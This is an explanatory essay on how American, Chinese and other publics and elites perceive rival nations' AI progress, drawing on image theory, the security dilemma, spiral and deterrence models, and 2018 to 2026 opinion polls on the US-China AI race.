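# How Publics and Elites See Rival AI Nations, and What Those Images Do to the AI Race

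## What is an image of a rival nation, and why would it matter in AI?

An image of a rival nation is a person's organised set of beliefs about that country's power, motives and character. Political scientists have long studied such images to explain wars and arms races. The subject now also comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, where the United States and China are the two leading powers and most people in each country learn about the other's work second-hand.

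In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 36% said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while 12% said the United States was more advanced, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, took the opposite view at a panel discussion that autumn. He said the United States still has the advantage and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

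Even if the public misjudges a rival, the effect of that mistake is unclear. Somebody who thinks China is ahead might want American companies to hurry, might decide that the race is lost and a treaty is the better option, or might not care. People who work on AI risk worry mostly about the first reaction because it feeds race dynamics. This term means the pressure on developers and governments to move faster, and to accept more risk, because a rival may get there first. Under that pressure, they would cut back on safety measures, which include testing, security, regulation, pauses and other steps that lower the risk from AI and may take time.

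### The rivalry since 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials came to treat AI as a contest over security as well as trade, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that nearly matched the best model OpenAI then offered the public, and many Americans stopped assuming that their country had a comfortable lead. Six months later the Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

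Officials from the two governments also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the main result of the Washington meeting, a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology. The governments also promised a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes a White House text that uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred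 term, and a Chinese text that uses "AI".

November 2026 is a fair example of how rivalry and talks happen together. On the 16th the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. On the 19th Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relays an account from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on the 20th that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

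Pollsters have also asked people in other countries, including Britain, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, about the two powers, and governments there have to choose how closely to tie themselves to either. Much of the older evidence on images of rivals comes from the Soviet Union and from Germany before the two world wars.

### Able, willing, and what they think of us

Threat perception is a judgement that another country is both able and willing to do harm. A person can be right about one and wrong about the other. An American official could know to the month how far Chinese models trail and still misjudge what Chinese leaders want to do with them, or could roughly understand Beijing's aims but overrate its laboratories. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates errors about an adversary's capabilities from errors about its intentions, and adds errors about third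 states. He connects these errors to war through overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes, and failures to prepare or deter, so both overestimating and underestimating a rival can contribute to war.

Pew asked only about capability. Intentions are harder to observe, so people often infer them from what they know, or think they know, about strength. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) describes how American estimates of Soviet intent during the Cold War were based on an analysis of capabilities combined with worst-case scenarios. When people judge intent this way, an error about capability also distorts their view of intent. A person who wrongly believes that China is ahead in AI would then find its government more threatening, without having learned anything about its plans.

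An image of a rival can also include second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the other side believes, for instance about us. They are a large part of the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how rivals misread each other. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own arms may frighten others, or that others may arm out of fear. If I am sure that you know I am peaceful, I can only conclude from your objection to my weapons that you are planning something.

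His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression, and he quoted the Bible about any that complained: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, if Soviet leaders were alarmed, they must be guilty. An American who feels certain that Beijing understands the chip restrictions as purely defensive would similarly see protests from Chinese ministries as a sign of guilt.

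The effect of an image also depends on who holds it. Elites here are people with direct influence on policy or development: officials, legislators, military officers, company leaders and expert advisers. A voter's belief that China is ahead affects AI policy only through them, if at all. Elites and the public may also influence each other. Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, cites a warning by the China scholar Tong Zhao that leaders, policy elites and the broader public in China feed one another's hostility in a loop Xi does not fully control. Jackson, who once worked on strategy at the Pentagon, thinks something similar happens in Washington, where nobody wants to look weak. Based on an insider's impression rather than a count, he calls opinion-makers in both countries "virtually all hawks".

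### The security dilemma

Most of what governments do to defend themselves also makes other countries less safe. Those countries respond in kind, and the first government ends up no safer than before, or less safe. This is the security dilemma. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy, which had to be large enough to protect the country's shipping. A fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Some AI systems have the same property. For example, a system that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a neighbour's.

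The dilemma can trap people who want the same thing. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau in which hunters surround a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will take the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. In AI, the stag corresponds to careful testing on both sides, and the rabbit to a hurried release.

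As an invented example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, rushing while the rival holds back is worth 3, rushing together 2, and holding back while the rival rushes 1. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint then brings 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and rushing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose people come to see a rival's win as a catastrophe, so the value of holding back while the rival rushes falls from 1 to −8. Restraint is then the better choice only if *p* is above 10/11, about 91%. People's image of the rival affects both their estimate of *p* and how bad they think it would be to lose. Jervis likewise remarks that extreme differences in values and ideology make the dilemma worse.

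Not everyone would accept that AI is a stag hunt. If rushing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round each side does better by rushing, however much it trusts the other. Trust matters again if the game is repeated, because each side can respond to the other's last move.

An image of a rival can also keep people from considering an option at all. In 1903 a British officer wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian frontier. He considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

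### A frightened rival or an ambitious one

When the other side builds up its strength, there are two standard ways to read it, and Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, set them apart. A useful summary is MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note. (Jervis himself wrote only of "deterrence"; the note added the word "model".)

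In the spiral model, the rival is afraid. One government punishes or threatens the other, expecting better behaviour, but the other gets angry or frightened and hardens its position. The first government concludes that it was too mild and punishes more. Two countries with minor differences can end up in a grave confrontation this way, so in this model conciliation is the safer policy.

In the deterrence model the rival is aggressive, so firmness is the safer policy. If a government makes concessions, again expecting better behaviour, the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally decides to stand firm, the rival may discount its warnings, go too far and start a war.

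The two cases call for opposite advice, but the build-up itself often doesn't show an observer which advice to take. For example, China might start a programme to make advanced chips at home because it fears being cut off or because it wants to dominate. If a fearful government and a domineering one are equally likely to start such a programme, news of it shouldn't change an observer's opinion of Beijing's motives. In practice, people usually read a motive into it anyway. Those who already think the rival is aggressive see aggression, and the others see fear. Only an act that one kind of government would perform and the other would avoid can distinguish the two. A Chinese analyst reading about American restrictions on chips faces the same problem.

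A mistaken image of a rival does harm whether it makes the rival seem too hostile or too trustworthy. Jervis, who is known for the spiral model, gives an example of the second error. He writes that the British of the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the First World War, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and that the policy they based on this belief "helped destroy Europe".

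The teaching note lists conditions that favor firmness: the rival is an aggressor and knows it, its claims are illegitimate, it is strong, or it is asking for things that would add to its power to take more. These conditions do not settle the AI case. China and the United States are both strong, and a lead in AI may well help its owner extend it, which supports being firm. But neither government regards itself as the aggressor, and according to the note, firmness is riskier against such a state. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. He argues that a policy of military advantage and resolve, the usual prescription for China and Russia, fits greedy states, but that with an insecure state policymakers have to reckon with the security dilemma. Jackson doubts that either Beijing or Washington is purely defensive. A government can be both greedy and insecure,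 depending on the issue, and its officials can differ.

Scholars also disagree about how much a spiral depends on error. The teaching note includes misperception in its definition. But *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral, because governments that seek only security can compete even when no one reasons badly. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticizes Jervis for never explaining what a spiral consists of. In one of Van Evera's own types, a government takes defensive measures "deliberately and wittingly". If he is right, teaching officials about the dilemma will not always get them out of it.

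### From an image to a decision about safety

The claim that hostile images make AI more dangerous is really several claims in a row:

1. Something happens, or somebody reports it. A company in the other country releases a model, say, or its government announces a plan.
2. The news changes people's image of that country, or their existing image decides how they take the news.
3. From the image they judge how urgent it is to be first.
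4. That judgement changes a decision about safety measures. Officials drop a rule, or a company cuts a round of testing short.
5. People in the rival country notice and react, and their reaction is the next piece of news.

Each link needs its own evidence, since any of them could fail while the rest hold. A poll can show what people believe, but not whether an official acted on it. A survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen respondents different texts or questions, can show that a text changes opinions, but not that the change affects decisions in a laboratory. Records of actual decisions come closest to showing such an effect, though officials who cite a rival to explain a decision may have had other reasons.

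Trump's position in September 2026 seems to show urgency leading to a decision on safety. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. However, a president who disliked regulation anyway might have given the same explanation, and at the same summit he agreed to the alert channel, which is itself a safety measure. Bessent later said the dialogue was meant in part to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Worry about a rival may therefore encourage some safety measures and discourage others.

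The causation could also run the other way. People who want to build AI quickly, for profit or prestige, may use a hostile image of a rival to justify a decision they have already made. Jervis allows for something similar when he notes that cooperation is harder where a military-industrial complex values arms for its own reasons.

The chain doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, either. China's laboratories may be close behind and its leaders may intend to win, and Chinese officials may be equally correct about American intentions. Accurate images would then make both countries hurry just as much, and better information would do little to slow them. Some way to check on the other side might help. Jervis argues that when each government would hold back if it expected the other to, inspection can relieve the immediate worry and warn of danger, and that splitting one large bargain into a series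 of small ones limits what either side loses if the other cheats.

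## How do people come to see another country as a threat?

People already have some picture of a rival country when they hear news about it. Political psychologists explain this picture with image theory, which says that people make three rough judgements about another country: whether it is stronger or weaker than their own, how its culture or standing compares, and whether it threatens them or offers them an opportunity. These judgements tend to combine into one of a few stock images, such as "enemy" or "ally", and each image makes some policies seem natural.

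### From Boulding to five images

The idea began as a correction to the English mathematician Lewis Richardson's equations for arms races, in which one nation's hostility grows with the other's. Boulding (1959), in *National Images and International Systems*, pointed out that leaders respond only to the hostility they think they see. Suppose the leaders of two countries are each half as hostile next year as they believe the other side is this year. If both start at 10 and judge each other correctly, their hostility falls to 5 and then to 2.5. If both see three times as much hostility as there is, it rises to 15 and then to 22.5.

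Boulding thought that people form most of their impressions of nationality in childhood, usually within the family. In old, established nations, leaders grow up with the same folk image as everyone else, so he rejected the idea that the powerful cleverly impose it. Leaders can still change the image somewhat. Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, found that Americans were more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary after politicians had described it in dehumanising terms. But Boulding thought that leaders who stray too far from the common image lose power. His account fits AI only in part, because Chinese language models are too new for today's adults to have learned about them from their parents as children. They may well have learned an image of China, though, and can extend it to a technology they know little about.

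In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Holsti distinguished a person's belief system, their complete view of the world, from the images of particular countries that depend on it. He compared what Dulles said about the Soviet Union's hostility, strength and success with Dulles's overall judgement of the country. When Dulles thought Soviet policy was becoming less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to weakness or failure, and his opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve. Dulles had allies and a Congress to persuade, so his statements may not show exactly what he believed.

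Most such research during the Cold War was about the enemy image. Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995), in *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model*, considered this too narrow and proposed four more images, each with its own expected strategy. The table gives all five images in simplified form.

| Image | Its power compared with ours | Its culture or status compared with ours | Threat or opportunity | Policy that seems natural |
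|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | About equal | About equal | Threat | Contain and deter it |
| Ally | About equal | About equal | Opportunity for both | Cooperate |
| Dependent (or colony) | Weaker | Lower | Opportunity to control it | Direct it, or intervene |
| Imperialist | Stronger | Higher | Threat | Resist, often indirectly |
| Degenerate | Equal or stronger | Lower: rich but lacking will or discipline | Opportunity to gain at its expense | Press it and take risks |

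Herrmann and Fischerkeller applied the scheme to pairs of states across the Persian Gulf from 1977 to 1990, and argued that it helped explain otherwise puzzling behaviour. This is a fairly weak test, because scholars who already know how events turned out can often find an image to match. It does suggest that the scheme can be used outside the American-Soviet rivalry.

Real images do not always fit one row. Abbe (2026) notes in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, that the US secretary of war calls China the "pacing threat" and the Chinese government calls the United States the "strong enemy". Both phrases suggest the enemy image. But a Chinese official who thinks of the "Century of Humiliation", the period from about 1840 when foreign powers forced unequal treaties on China, might hold something closer to the imperialist image and see the United States as a stronger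 power that wants to keep others down.

### One model release, two images

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that nearly matches the best American one. The company lets anyone download it for free, publishes a short safety report, and invites American laboratories to test the model jointly.

An American official who holds the enemy image concludes that China has caught up. He believes the free download is meant to make foreign businesses depend on Chinese technology and to deprive American companies of income. He thinks the safety report is a show for foreigners and the invitation is a way to learn American testing methods. He declines the invitation and wants tighter chip restrictions and a faster American programme.

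His colleague holds the degenerate image. She thinks China has money and engineers but is badly run. She assumes that the company copied American work and gives the model away because nobody would pay for it. She believes the safety report is short because the staff were careless, and she takes the invitation as a sign that they need help. She declines too, because she thinks this is the time to widen the lead.

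Both officials want to hurry, although only the first is afraid. Evidence that Chinese leaders have peaceful aims might slow him down but would do little to slow her, since she never thought China was much of a danger. An official with the ally image would probably accept the invitation.

### Experimental tests

Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, tested whether the parts of the enemy, ally, colony and degenerate images go together, whether each image affects how people interpret new information, and whether it predicts which policy they choose. The parts of three of the four images did go together, even among people with no experience of analysing foreign affairs. For the enemy image, people's beliefs and feelings together predicted their choice of policy. A briefing that corrects an official's beliefs about China but doesn't address his anger may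 therefore change his policy preference less than the briefer hopes.

Alexander, Brewer and Herrmann (1999) ran three experiments in which participants read a scenario about their own group and another one, and imagined themselves in it. The researchers varied the relationship between the groups and looked for four images of the other group: ally, enemy, dependent and "barbarian", a threatening and powerful group of lower status. In the first two experiments, describing the relationship was enough to produce the image that the theory predicts. Participants who were physically worked up for an unrelated reason formed some images more readily. The third experiment used an indirect measure and found that the images also arise spontaneously.

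This supports the theory's central claim that people's image of another country follows from their own country's relationship with it. If so, American hostility towards Chinese AI comes partly from the two countries' positions relative to each other, and some of it would remain even if every newspaper covered China fairly.

*Images and policy preferences* (1997) reports an experiment in which people took part in a simulated international conflict. Participants who were led to believe that the two sides had a hostile history thought worse of their opponents and chose more aggressive policies.

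Many experiments on images use invented countries because a researcher can change the strength of "Country B" and leave everything else alone, which is hard to do with China. However, the description of such a country gives participants judgements of power, culture and threat that people normally have to form from scattered information. Americans, for example, do not agree on whether China is ahead in AI. An invented country also has no past, so the experiment cannot show how people weigh a new fact against decades of older impressions. Some participants may picture a real country anyway. Participants also face no consequences for misjudging Country B, as an official might for misjudging China.

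Castano, Bonacossa and Gries (2016), in *National Images as Integrated Schemas*, studied images of a real country using subliminal priming, which means showing people words too briefly for them to notice. In a pilot study, the priming changed how powerful people thought a nation was. In the first main experiment, the hidden adjectives suited the ally, enemy or dependent image, and participants then rated the country in line with that image on a questionnaire from Alexander and colleagues. In the second, the change in image accounted statistically for the effect of the hidden words on people's foreign policy preferences. A few adjectives therefore seem able to call up a whole image, even of a country people already know. However, psychologists have had trouble repeating many other priming results, and the preferences measured in the laboratory may not last.

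### Why an enemy image is hard to change

People who hold an enemy image can use it to explain away evidence against it. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a rival government is hostile, and that government offers to share data on AI accidents. If a peaceful government would make such an offer 80% of the time and a hostile one 50% of the time, the observer should now be about 85% sure that the rival is hostile. After five separate offers, he should be about 46% sure. But if he believes that a hostile government would make the offer as a trick, just as often as a peaceful one would make it, he stays at 90% however many offers arrive. His arithmetic is correct, so any mistake is in his assumption about tricks. Dulles's habit of explaining Soviet moderation by weakness had much the same effect.

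The rival's citizens may be reasoning in the same way. The social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and in 1961 published an account of how people there saw Americans. Abbe quotes his conclusion that their distorted picture was "curiously similar to our view of them". Bronfenbrenner called this a mirror image and warned that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since each side took the other's acts as aggression and missed interests they had in common. Soviet citizens had good reason to repeat the official line to a visiting American, which weakens his evidence. Still, Abbe finds a similar pattern today, with Washington and Beijing each describing the other's conduct as expansionist, escalatory and exploitative.

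In a 1960s experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found a double standard in how American students judged foreign policy. He asked them to rate the same acts, presented as either American or Soviet. They generally rated an act more favourably when they thought the United States had done it.

The students' double standard does not prove that they were wrong, because who does something can be evidence of why they do it. If a neighbour with a criminal record and a neighbour who is a locksmith both carry lock picks, it is reasonable to worry more about the first. But people go wrong when they forget that the other side applies a double standard too. Abbe cites an example from Jervis. During a 1967 truce in the Vietnam War, American policymakers saw North Vietnamese forces in the south as proof of continued aggression. They failed to acknowledge that the United States was also sending more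 troops and supplies, which could look just as aggressive to the North Vietnamese.

### Does strength make people feel safer?

Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that leaders worry more as their country gets stronger. He thinks a sense of national power leads people to rely on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which tend to increase the threat they perceive.

In a July 2021 survey, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had a 10% chance of eventually using its weapons against them. About half read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack had a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour's nuclear programme. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of destroying it. The stated danger was the same for both groups, but those leading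 the stronger country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China.

Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults in May 2024. He added a weaker country, whose attack would have only a 5% chance of success, and described the neighbour as poorer, undemocratic and not an ally so that participants would be less inclined to fill in those details themselves. Participants who imagined leading the powerful country were more likely to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions than those who imagined leading the weaker one, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They also felt more urgency and more confidence in their assessment. The difference in support for an attack was much larger, at 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

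Pomeroy counts urgency and a preference for risky action now over possible losses later as signs of intuitive thinking, but these answers could also come from careful calculation. Somebody with a 90% chance of success has a sound reason to favour attacking now, and may then exaggerate the danger to justify the attack. Pomeroy has separate evidence on intuition from a survey about a future conflict over Taiwan. Americans who had to answer under time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to think it had aggressive intentions.

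Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, and found that those who felt Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. In 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, words for American strength were more closely associated with words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats than words for American weakness were. These are correlations, and the causation could run from threat to power, since officials who feared Moscow had good reason to discuss their own missiles. Pomeroy acknowledges that other researchers have got different results. In experiments by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, people on the stronger side saw less military threat.

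His result also seems to conflict with image theory, in which an enemy is about equal in power and a much weaker country is seen as a dependent. The two may be compatible, because a neighbour that is about to get the bomb will not be weak for long. Americans who think they lead in AI may similarly see China as a weaker country that is about to catch up.

Pomeroy expects building up American power relative to China to make Americans feel more threatened by China. If that holds for AI, a longer American lead would not make officials in Washington more patient about safety testing. However, the strong countries in his work could probably stop a rival's programme by force, and a lead in AI models does not give a country that ability.

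### American and Chinese observers

Many of the experiments on images of other countries took place in the West. Abbe reviews psychological research on how East Asians and Westerners explain behaviour. On average, Americans explain a person's behaviour by character, while East Asians also consider the situation. For example, when a speaker is paid to argue for a position, Americans still tend to assume he believes it. An American who reads a speech by the head of a Chinese AI company might make the same mistake and overlook how much the executive has to gain by echoing the Communist Party.

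In one experiment, a "director" told American and Chinese students to move objects in a grid. The director could not see some of the objects, so the students had to keep the director's view in mind to move the right ones. Of the American students, 65% moved a wrong object or asked for clarification, compared with one Chinese student. Expectations about the future differ too, with Chinese participants more likely to predict that a trend would change and Americans that it would continue. Two observers who watch China narrow the gap in AI might therefore disagree about the next three years for reasons unrelated to the technology.

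According to Abbe, Chinese observers hold a more negative image of the United States than Americans hold of China, although American views may be becoming more negative too. This may seem surprising if Chinese observers are better at seeing another point of view. Experiments by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues offer one possible reason. When participants wanted a quick and definite answer, as people often do when tired or short of time, Americans explained behaviour by the character of individuals, and Chinese participants explained it by the character of groups. A nation is a group, so Chinese officials in a crisis could be as ready as American ones to decide that the other country is aggressive by nature.

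The cultural differences are uncertain. British and Taiwanese adults showed similar biases in another version of the director task, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences. Many of the studies Abbe reviews had Japanese or Korean participants. An average across ordinary people is also weak evidence about the few dozen officials who decide a country's AI policy. Abbe warns that cultural traditions are only one influence on institutions. She also finds that taking the rival's perspective can backfire when people already feel threatened.

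### When the enemy image is right

Baroch (1982) attacked the idea that hostility between countries is mostly a mistake, an impression that research on enemy images can leave. His paper, *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He uses "mirror image" differently from Bronfenbrenner. For Baroch, the fallacy is assuming that the other side is like us and judging Soviet aims by the standards of an ordinary Western state.

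Six months earlier the Polish government had imposed martial law to crush Solidarity, an independent trade union with about ten million members. A Washington Post correspondent attributed Soviet conduct to desperation and self-defence. Baroch found it hard to believe in historic Russian fears when Soviet missiles could reach all of Western Europe and Soviet conventional forces outnumbered NATO's. In his view Marxist-Leninist ideology drove Soviet policy, and the ruling party could never accept a free union because the party's power depended on total control. He also cited a CIA report that the Soviet Union was presenting itself as a normal great power with hawks and doves so that Americans would make concessions to strengthen the doves.

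Some evidence supports Baroch. Poland did impose martial law in 1981, and observers who expected the party to share power that year were wrong. A government can also fake moderation. The British who thought Hitler's grievances were limited would have judged him more accurately if they had held an enemy image of Germany. Bronfenbrenner's finding is compatible with this, because two countries can describe each other in the same hostile words even when those words fit one of them better.

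But Baroch also quoted with approval Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's claim that all members of the Soviet leadership were united in seeking world conquest, and that talk of factions was a delusion. Within three years Mikhail Gorbachev led the country, and by the end of 1989 he had withdrawn its army from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The enemy image fairly described Soviet policy in Poland in 1981, but an American who treated every sign of a Soviet dove as propaganda would have been slow to notice these later changes.

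To guard against this, an observer can decide in advance which act would count against the image. For an American who is sure that Beijing wants to dominate through AI, that act might be agreeing to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. If he can't think of any such act, we can learn little about China from his confidence, even if he is right.

Another defence of enemy images is that a bias towards suspicion could be useful, because mistaking an enemy for a friend can be fatal, while the opposite mistake may only waste an opportunity. Pomeroy allows for this, and says that by "inflated" threat perception he does not mean worse judgement. The argument depends on false alarms doing little harm. But in AI, a company that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it may release a dangerous system after too little testing.

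## What do the American, Chinese and other publics believe about a rival's AI?

Many Americans think China is winning in AI. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 36% put China ahead, 12% put the United States ahead, 18% called the two countries about equal, and 33% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, about 55% put China ahead.

Women were more likely than men to say that China leads (41% vs. 31%), and Democrats were more likely than Republicans (43% vs. 30%). Some of the party gap may have little to do with AI, since Democrats who dislike Donald Trump may be more willing to say that the country is falling behind while he is president.

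Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Overall, 43% said extremely or very important, and 22% said not too important or not at all. Men cared more than women about leading (50% against 36%), and Republicans more than Democrats (54% against 34%). The groups more likely to think China is ahead were therefore less eager to beat it. Group averages could hide a link among individuals, since the Democrats who think China leads may also be the ones who want to catch up. But if believing that a rival is ahead reliably made people want to hurry, the groups more likely to believe it should also care more about leading. The largest gap was by age, with 56% of people aged 65 or over saying that leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

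### A poll with the opposite result

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Among its American respondents, 51% said the United States was ahead in AI and 24% said China was, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Timing can't explain much of the difference from Pew's results, since GZERO Media (2026) covered the Public First poll on June 22, the day Pew's interviews began.

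In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans chose China, 12 points more than in Public First's. Pew's "not sure" option, which a third of respondents chose, doesn't explain the gap. Even if all of them and everyone who said "about equal" had chosen the United States, China would still have had 36%. A larger share of AI users in Public First's sample would also explain little, because chatbot users and non-users in Pew's survey were equally likely to choose China. The wording may have mattered, since Public First asked about "capability and innovation", and Americans may think of their country as inventive even if they suspect that China is overtaking it. The two pollsters may also have recruited respondents differently. Until a survey asks the same people both questions, neither figure is strong evidence of what Americans believe.

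The Ronald Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) asked Americans to rate their own country without comparing it directly with China. It surveyed 2,507 adults between October 23 and November 3, 2025. About half of them rated American AI among technologies important for national security. Of these, 24% called it the best in the world, 52% one of the best, and 18% not one of the best. This result is compatible with both Pew's and Public First's, because someone who thinks the United States is second to China can still call American AI "one of the best".

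In the Reagan survey, the share of Americans who called American AI the best in the world was 17% in February 2021, 16% in November 2023, and 24% in both November 2024 and November 2025. DeepSeek's release came between the last two surveys and did not lower Americans' rating of American AI by much. The share who said "not one of the best" rose from 15% to 18%, but with about 1,250 respondents, a change that small could be chance.

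### 2018 and 1965

Americans rated Chinese AI research somewhat more highly than their own well before DeepSeek. In a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, each respondent rated either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, reports that 10% called American research the best in the world and 7% said the same of Chinese research. But 45% rated Chinese research "above average", compared with 36% for American research. In total, 52% rated Chinese research above average or best in the world, and 46% rated American research that way.

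Nobody in that survey compared the two countries directly. Respondents rating China might have been comparing it with South Korea or Germany, and those rating the United States might have been comparing it with Japan. GovAI concluded that Americans underestimated both countries. It noted that 34% of people presenting papers at a leading AI conference in 2017 had American affiliations and 23% had Chinese ones, and that the United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and China had 23%. Americans may just be modest about their country's science. GovAI cites an earlier comparison in which 45% of members of a large American scientific association called the country's scientific achievements the best in the world, but only 15% of the public did.

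In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in AI, only 15% of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares this with a 1965 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans thought the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in space.

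The comparison makes Americans look more pessimistic than it should, because it sets the 1965 public's view of who was ahead at the time against the 2025 public's confidence about who will be ahead in a decade. Someone who is sure the United States leads now, but gives it a 60% chance of still leading in 2035, might well say he isn't confident. A fair comparison would need either the 1965 public's forecast for 1975 or the 2025 public's view of who led in 2025.

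### Are the people who say China is ahead wrong?

People who think China is ahead are wrong if "ahead" means having the best model, though perhaps not by much. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the top American and Chinese models a few percentage points apart on hard benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The gap used to be larger.

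A percentage-point gap in test scores is a poor guide to how far behind a country is. Suppose the best American model scores 60% on a test and the best Chinese model scores 40%. A year later, they score 97% and 94%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 3, partly because the American model has almost no room left to improve. On a harder test, the Chinese model might be as many months behind as it was before. A newspaper reader who sees only the 3-point gap would reasonably conclude that the race is nearly even.

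Rankings of particular skills are mixed too. In mid-2026, eight of the top ten models on Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they build the visible part of websites, came from one American company, Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was eighth and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 was ninth, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported. No model from OpenAI or Google was in the top ten. It was therefore equally accurate to say that the United States had the best model and that two Chinese companies had beaten every American company except Anthropic.

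Other meanings of "ahead" favour China more clearly. Zhipu sold a newer model, GLM-5.2, at roughly a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium products. For a small business in Brazil that wants a model good enough to answer customers' emails, the country with the best cheap model is ahead. Somebody else might count factory robots, military systems, or the number of people who use AI at work. Pew asked which country is "more advanced" in "developing" AI and left respondents to choose the measure.

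So a large share of the 36% may have understood the question differently from how an AI researcher would. This ambiguity matters most for the AI race when others read about the result. A legislator who reads that Americans think China is ahead may take it as evidence about frontier models, when the respondents may have been thinking of cheap apps or delivery robots.

The Next Web suggests that people abroad have absorbed headlines about cheap, capable Chinese models. That is plausible for 2026, but it can't be the whole explanation in the United States, where people already rated Chinese AI research slightly higher than American research in 2018. One estimate from that time, cited by GovAI, put China's AI capability at about half of America's. The American lead later narrowed, which made the public's belief less wrong even if people were no better informed.

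### What are Americans afraid of?

RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, and how concerned they would be if China became the leader. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or more to each question. The maximum score was given by 37% for the importance of American leadership and by 38% for concern about China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls this a "resounding yes" to the view that AI is a competition the country must win.

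RAND's online table for American leadership numbers its rows from 1 to 11, although the scale runs from 0 to 10, so the row marked 11 holds the people who answered 10. Readers checking the 72% can easily take the labels literally and add rows 6 to 11. That gives 85%, which wrongly includes the 13% in row 6 who chose the midpoint, 5.

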